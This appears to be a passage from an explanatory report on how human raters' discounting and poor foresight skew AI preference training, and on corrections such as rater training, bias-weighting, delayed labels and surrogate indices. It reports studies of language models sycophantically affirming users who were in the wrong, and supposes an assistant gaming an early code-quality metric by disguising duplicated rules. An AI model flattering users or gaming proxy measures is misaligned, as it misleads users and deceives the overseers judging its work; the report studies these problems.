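Experiments support OpenAI's point that users can favour agreeable answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

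The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-turn chat with a model set up to either affirm or criticise their actions. The table shows how much the affirming replies changed people's answers on seven-point scales.

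| Experiment | Quality of the reply | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's supposed author | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In all three experiments, people rated the replies that left them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour more highly, and were more likely to say they would return for similar advice after reading them. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read affirming replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read critical ones. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not significantly reduce its effect on their judgement.

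The researchers asked about willingness to repair the relationship straight after the reply or chat, so the answers don't show what people did later. Some may have cooled down and apologised the next week. Others may have been right not to apologise, since no independent judge had decided who was at fault in the real conflicts. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The higher ratings could therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery.

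If leaving the conflict unresolved does cause harm later, any of the three causes could explain why people rated the replies so highly. The evidence is clearest for poor foresight. Affirming replies made people more certain that they were right, and someone who sees nothing to apologise for will probably expect less trouble from not apologising. Buyers in the hindsight study similarly expected no trouble from a product that the assistant had misdescribed. Affirming replies also mentioned the other person less often. But part of the harm would fall on that person, so the rater might care less about it even if she foresaw it. Present bias might also matter, since an apology is unpleasant now and its benefits come later. Cheng and colleagues did not design the experiments to separate these explanations.

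### Do language models discount hyperbolically?

Researchers have also asked language models the kind of money questions that economists ask people. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between $1,000 immediately and various sums paid after 1 to 60 months. It used these choices to estimate the delayed sum equivalent to $1,000 now for each model, then compared how well exponential and hyperbolic curves fitted the results. The hyperbolic curve closely fitted the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Across the models tested, the hyperbolic fit improved with model size while the exponential fit worsened.

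The paper interprets this as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on future value. The curve's shape gives some support for that, because hyperbolic discounting reduces distant sums less than exponential discounting that matches it at one year. But the shape alone does not determine how impatient a model is, because the discount parameter k could be high or low.

An earlier paper, *LLM economicus?* (2024), fitted the hyperbolic formula to models' choices about sums of up to $1,000 over delays from one month to 50 years. Every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do. Those models are now old, and the result does not contradict the finding about shape, since a model can discount both steeply and hyperbolically.

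A good hyperbolic fit is also weak evidence of present bias, because language models might make the same kind of errors that gave people a hyperbolic curve in the "shrinking" problems. A model reversing its choice when both payments moved into the future would be better evidence, but *Utility Engineering* did not test this because one option was always immediate.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests whether a model reverses its choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later when a long delay is added to both. However, a model could also reverse its choice because it had seen the same puzzle in an economics textbook.

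*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes models' explanations of their choices between a shrinking sum in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. According to one, the model preferred 17 cents in one week but switched to the later payment when the earlier one fell to 16 cents. That implies an annual discount rate between about 280% and 390%, roughly what Thaler's subjects showed for a wait of one month. The explanation also describes hyperbolic discounting as a common pattern in such choices. It may not reflect how the model really chose, but it suggests that the model had learned about hyperbolic discounting from text.

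### Raters or ordinary text

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, much of it written by people, and then train it on preference data. The text includes economics papers about Thaler's experiments, loan advertisements, financial advice and stories about people who couldn't wait. A model that predicts such text well could reproduce human discounting before any rater has judged its answers. GPT-4o had been through both stages, so researchers cannot tell from its curve which stage caused the discounting.

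The hyperbolic fit improves with model size, which is compatible with the text explanation because larger models generally imitate human writing better. But developers may also give their larger models more preference training. To separate these two explanations, researchers would have to ask the same model the same questions before and after preference training. If the curve was already hyperbolic before and did not change, raters could not have caused it. If it became steeper, they might have, although developers often also train the model on example answers between those two points, which could affect the result.

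Comparing a model's choices before and after preference training would still require care. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) notes that discount curves designed for people may not best describe an AI's choices, and that researchers have to check whether a model's preferences are stable across contexts. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question instead of answering it, so a change in its choices after preference training could partly reflect that it has learned to answer questions.

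A model's choices about money may be a poor guide to how it weighs problems the user will face later. Raters might prefer financial answers that sound prudent, and training on those ratings would make the model choose the larger, later payment more often. The same raters might approve of code with duplicated parsing rules because it works today. The assistant would then seem patient in a money experiment but still write code that needs repair in eight weeks.

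Testing the reward model on outputs that need known repairs would be more direct. Suppose it gives a clean version of the import module a score of 2. The score falls to 1 when the code comes with a note that it needs a three-day repair immediately, but only to 1.2 when the note is that the repair will be needed in eight weeks. The reward model gives the later repair 80% of the weight of the immediate one. If the code has the same fault but no note, and the score falls only to 1.9, most of the penalty is missing because the reward model has not detected the fault.

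Reward models usually start as language models, so the 80% weight could still come from ordinary text. Researchers could check this by training a second reward model from the same language model on ratings from people who had already repaired similar code. If the second model also gave the later repair 80% of the weight but lowered its score for the unannounced fault much more than the first did, the raters' experience would have improved the model's foresight without changing its discounting.

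## Tests of ways to correct the discount

One way to correct the neglect of later costs would be to train models on ratings from people who have already repaired similar code. Researchers have tested several other corrections, mostly on different kinds of error. These change how people judge, change how much each judgement counts in training, or replace the rating given at delivery with later evidence.

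### Changing what raters count

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare short clips from a driving game. The vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People can compare clips by partial return, which is the points scored within each clip, or by regret, which is how far the moves fell short of the best possible ones. Regret depends on where the vehicle ends up.

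Suppose the destination is five moves away and each clip lasts three moves. The first vehicle picks up a coin but ends the clip six moves from the destination, while the second gets no coin but ends two moves away. Within the clips, the first scores −2 and the second −3, so the first is better by partial return. Counting the rest of the drive, the first scores 42 and the second 45, so the second is better by regret. A rating that ignores later repairs resembles partial return.

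The researchers first showed people one of the two figures for each clip, without telling them to use it. Each group had about 40 people, and their choices moved significantly towards the figure they saw. This is like telling the developer that the import module will need a three-day repair. Raters don't normally have that figure when they rate code, and the researchers present this experiment only as a proof of concept.

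They then taught groups of ten to calculate one of the figures and practise using it, which also worked for both figures. But when people moved on to a different game, only those trained on partial return kept significantly to what they had learned. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired the others. People without training also already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

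The simplest change was to reword the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", one group of nine people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another group of nine saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?". Asking about immediate outcomes produced a small but significant shift towards partial return, while asking about decision-making did not produce a significant shift towards regret. The groups were very small, but the result suggests that a form asking how useful an answer is right now could make raters more short-sighted.

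Encouragingly, people tended to look beyond the end of the clip without any help, but they could see the whole map and had learned the rules. A rater who receives a new module of code has nothing comparable to help her predict where it will cause trouble. The game also involved no real delay, so the experiments provide little evidence about impatience. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for training language models on longer tasks, since most current training compares single responses.

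### Imagining the future

Psychologists have tried to reduce discounting itself through episodic future thinking, in which people vividly imagine an event in their own future. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, describes the usual procedure. Participants list events they expect at various dates, such as a wedding or a holiday. They then choose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later, which is labelled with an event planned for that day. In 20 of the 24 experiments the review covers, people discounted less than in the control condition.

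Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, in *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, combined 174 effect sizes from 48 articles. Imagining the future increased patience by an average of 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.55). If patience follows a normal curve, the average person who imagined the future was more patient than about 67% of the control group. The analysis included many unpublished experiments, and the effect remained significant after further corrections for publication bias.

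In *Mix and Match*, a study of 160 people, O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018) found that imagining future events reduced discounting whether or not the events matched the dates of the payments. *Putting prospection into practice*, a review of methods, reports that the events must be in the future, but that neutral events worked about as well as pleasant ones.

Having developers imagine future events could help separate discounting from poor foresight. Before rating the import module, one group could imagine a family dinner eight weeks away, while another imagined having to change the module then. Imagining the dinner should make developers more patient without giving them any information about the code. Imagining the change might also lead them to look for the duplicated parsing rules, so if the second group's ratings fell further than the first's, the difference would probably come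 from better foresight.

In an experiment with 32 people, *The Value of Emotion* found that imagining pleasant events reduced choices of the immediate payment from 49% to 39%. The experiment was based on the idea that the emotion matters. If so, imagining an unpleasant repair could help less, or could even make people less patient.

The effects of episodic future thinking vary considerably between studies. Hollis-Hansen, O'Donnell and colleagues (2019), in *Improvements in episodic future thinking methodology*, suggest that control groups are partly responsible. Many control groups are asked to recall recent events, which can itself lead people to think about the future.

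Most of this research concerns money, but some covers choices that can cause harm later. According to *It will be worth it, in the end*, the benefit for health-related choices such as overeating is about as large as for money, and one study reduced the calories people ate in a food court. But the usual money task always includes an immediate option, so it can't distinguish a rise in people's β from less discounting of every period or more trust in the later payment.

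Correcting present bias can improve ratings only to a limited extent. A rater with a β of 0.83 who foresees 30% of a repair gives it 25% of its full weight. Removing her present bias would raise that to 30%. Hiring developers with broad experience might raise both β and the share of a repair that raters foresee, although the survey evidence that such developers discount less is weak.

### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

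Developers could leave the raters alone and change how their judgements count. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a language model to estimate the probability, D, that a recorded preference reflects a cognitive bias. A formula turns this into a weight, w:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the probability at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the larger of the paper's two tests, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a comparison with a 30% chance of bias had a weight of 0.95 and one with a 50% chance had a weight of 0.05. The reward model then learns from the usual formula with the weight added:

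probability of preferring A = 1/(1 + e^(−w(r_A − r_B)))

The paper calls this weight β, but it has nothing to do with present bias.

The researchers tested the method on multiple-choice questions designed to provoke 29 biases. They created the preference data themselves, and in most versions they labelled the biased answer as preferred more often than the correct one. The table shows how often the trained model chose correctly on new questions. Before this training, the model chose correctly 42.4% of the time.

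| Biased labels for each correct label | Ordinary training | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The improvement depended on how often the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its verdicts in those cases. Developers would need similar examples of ratings in which the rater had neglected a later drawback.

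The dataset comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* and includes hyperbolic discounting and the planning fallacy. Its questions concern managers' decisions and contain the relevant information, so the judge doesn't have to discover a hidden fault. A language model might also share the bias it is meant to detect. The 20 models tested in that paper averaged 0.24 for hyperbolic discounting, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum.

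Every version of the training data also contained some correct labels. Suppose 100 raters compare the import module (A) with a cleaner version (B), and 75 choose A because they are in a hurry. The judge detects this and gives each of their choices a weight of 0.05, and each of the 25 choices of B a weight of 0.95. A then has a total weight of 3.75 and B has 23.75, so the careless ratings no longer decide the result and the reward model ranks B higher.

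Now suppose none of the raters thinks of the repair. With a benefit of 1 and a noise scale of 0.2, as in the earlier examples, about 993 in 1,000 would choose A and 7 would choose B by accident. The same weights give totals of about 50 for A and 7 for B, so A still wins. A stricter judge could reduce A's total further, but the ranking would then depend on seven accidental choices, which contain no information about the size of the repair.

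Lowering all the weights equally doesn't help either. If w falls from 1 to 0.5, the reward model has to double A's lead to fit the same choices. In the paper's tests, fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 all produced models that mostly chose the biased answers.

A judge that can detect that raters overlooked a repair must have identified, at least roughly, what needs repairing. Developers would do better to show raters what the judge found and ask them to choose again, so that the data accounts for the overlooked repair.

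### Dividing out β

If developers knew raters' β, they could restore a cost's full weight by dividing the discounted cost by β. They would first need to separate the cost from the benefit. In the earlier example, where A's benefit is 1, the rater subtracts 0.91 for the cost, and dividing that by a β of 0.7 gives the full cost of 1.3.

This requires an accurate β for the people and outputs concerned. The Berkeley experiment with Greek letters estimated β with a confidence interval of about 0.82 to 0.95. Using the lower end would put A's value at −0.11, but using the upper end would put it at 0.04 and reverse the decision. Developers could estimate β themselves with the two-date comparison, using raters who know about the repair and will have to do it. β also varies from person to person, so correcting everyone by the average would introduce errors for raters who have no present bias.

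If the rater never considered a later problem, it counts for zero in her rating, and dividing by any β leaves it at zero. For problems she does foresee, it may be simpler to ask on the form how many hours of repair she expects and let developers decide how much those hours should count. Impatience has no obvious way to affect her estimate of hours, although the planning fallacy could make it too low.

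### Waiting for the consequences

Hindsight ratings avoid both discounting and poor foresight, but they require waiting. Simulated hindsight, as in the shopping study, removes the wait but requires a simulator that can predict the repair. Without one, developers have to collect delayed labels from people.

*Learning through Discernment* (2026) tested a mild form of waiting in a small language model that learns from users' reactions as it works. The new version scored a reaction only when the verdict was clear. On 2,622 recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and abandoned requests as successes, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. But it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. Clear verdicts were so scarce that their effect on the model faded after the first two weeks. In one of five runs, performance fell to zero after the model learned from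 a single abandoned request. The verdicts still came from users' reactions, so the test did not cover problems that appear weeks later.

More labels go missing when the delay is longer, and they rarely go missing at random. Suppose 40 of 100 developers have to repair a module within eight weeks. Some of those 40 have stopped using the assistant by then, so only a quarter of them reply to a follow-up question, compared with half of the other 60. The company receives 10 replies reporting a repair and 30 reporting none, and concludes that 25% of modules needed repair, when the true figure is 40%.

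It can also be hard to tell which output caused the repair. In eight weeks the developer may accept dozens of other changes, some of which interact with the parsing rules. Online platforms have the same difficulty, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms keep adding new features during many long experiments, so the result reflects a whole sequence of changes.

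The company may have replaced the assistant by the time the labels arrive. The labels could still help train a reward model if the new assistant makes similar mistakes, but they wouldn't cover new kinds of mistakes.

A company could reduce these problems by following up a random sample instead of relying on users to reply. It could pay maintainers to extend 1,000 accepted modules and record how much repair each one needed. If 40% needed repair, the estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points. This would still take time, but it would avoid dropout and make the cause of each repair easier to identify.

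### Early measures of later outcomes

Online platforms usually decide sooner, using early measurements to predict the later outcome. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of using a week's clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change will affect the number of daily users after six months. They note that chatbot developers may face a similar problem.

Early results usually point in the right direction. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix, and Sigerson and colleagues report that in 95% of them the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Most workshop participants thought that effects rarely changed sign, and that published work exaggerates how often they do because reversals make better stories.

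Many of the exceptions involve the quality of content, which makes them the cases most like a rating that leaves out later harm. Facebook stopped using several quality measures, including one against clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months. An assistant that writes attractive but poor code could produce the same pattern of early gains and later losses.

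Companies can combine several early measures into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the later outcome. For code, the index might use warnings from a checking program, duplicated lines and edits in the first two weeks. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that such an index could estimate effects on 18-month revenue after one month, with results indistinguishable from those based on the actual revenue. Choosing whom to target based on revenue from the first one to six months alone was not detectably better than existing practice.

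*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. The experiment must compare groups that differ only by chance, once researchers allow for known characteristics. The change must affect the later outcome only through the early measures, so code that is hard to understand but triggers no warnings would violate this assumption. The early measures must also predict the outcome in the new experiment as they did in the older data, which might not hold if an index built from human-written code is applied to an assistant's code.

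Even when the product doesn't change, early and later behaviour can be correlated because they share a hidden cause. For example, people with more free time use a service more both this week and next year, but getting someone to use it more this week won't give her more free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that ignoring such hidden causes leads to overestimates of long-term benefits. Short-term engagement can even rise while long-term retention falls.

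Some early measures also predict very little. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) measured how positive developers sounded in their prompts to an AI coding tool over four weeks. The correlation between tone and whether they returned in the next four weeks was 0.15, so tone accounted for only about 2% of the variation. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), which studied an online platform, had more success with actions that show deeper interest, such as saving an item, while large amounts of shallow browsing were often misleading. Similarly, whether a developer keeps an assistant's code might be more informative than a thumbs-up.

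User retention is still a poor measure of the work needed to repair an assistant's output. A developer may happily return to the assistant every week while a colleague repairs the code it wrote for her.

Training on an early measure is also risky, because the assistant may learn to improve the measure without improving the outcome. Workshop participants gave the example of sending users a notification every seven days to raise engagement on day seven. If developers penalised duplicated lines, an assistant could learn to make each copy of the parsing rules slightly different, which would hide the duplication and make the repair harder. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that companies need some long experiments to check whether an index still works.

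### Matching corrections to causes

The table shows which cause each correction could address, assuming it works as intended.

| Correction | Cause it could address | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Show raters the later consequences | Not foreseeing the cost | Clips from a driving game |
| Train raters or reword the question | Not considering the cost | Clips from driving and space games |
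| Imagine a future event | Discounting | Delayed money, eating and smoking |
| Give suspect comparisons less weight | Any cause, if enough other raters count the cost | Quiz questions with simulated labels |
| Divide by β | Present bias | Simulated choices, not ratings of AI outputs |
| Collect delayed labels | Discounting and not foreseeing the cost | Simulated purchases and clearer user reactions |
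| Use early predictors | Discounting and not foreseeing the cost | Later revenue, activity and retention |

Only episodic future thinking and early predictors are supported by substantial evidence on later outcomes. Some of the evidence on eating and smoking concerns later harm to the person choosing, but the platform studies mainly measure harm to the company, such as lost users. The other corrections have dealt with missing information, unclear feedback or mistakes in reasoning. None of these tests measured whether a correction reduced the later repair work caused by an AI output.

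None of these tests changed who has to deal with the later problems. Delayed labels would help if they came from the colleague who repaired the code instead of the developer who accepted it. A company could also tie part of hired annotators' pay to whether the outputs they approved needed repair later. That would give them a reason to look for later problems, although their present bias would weaken this incentive.
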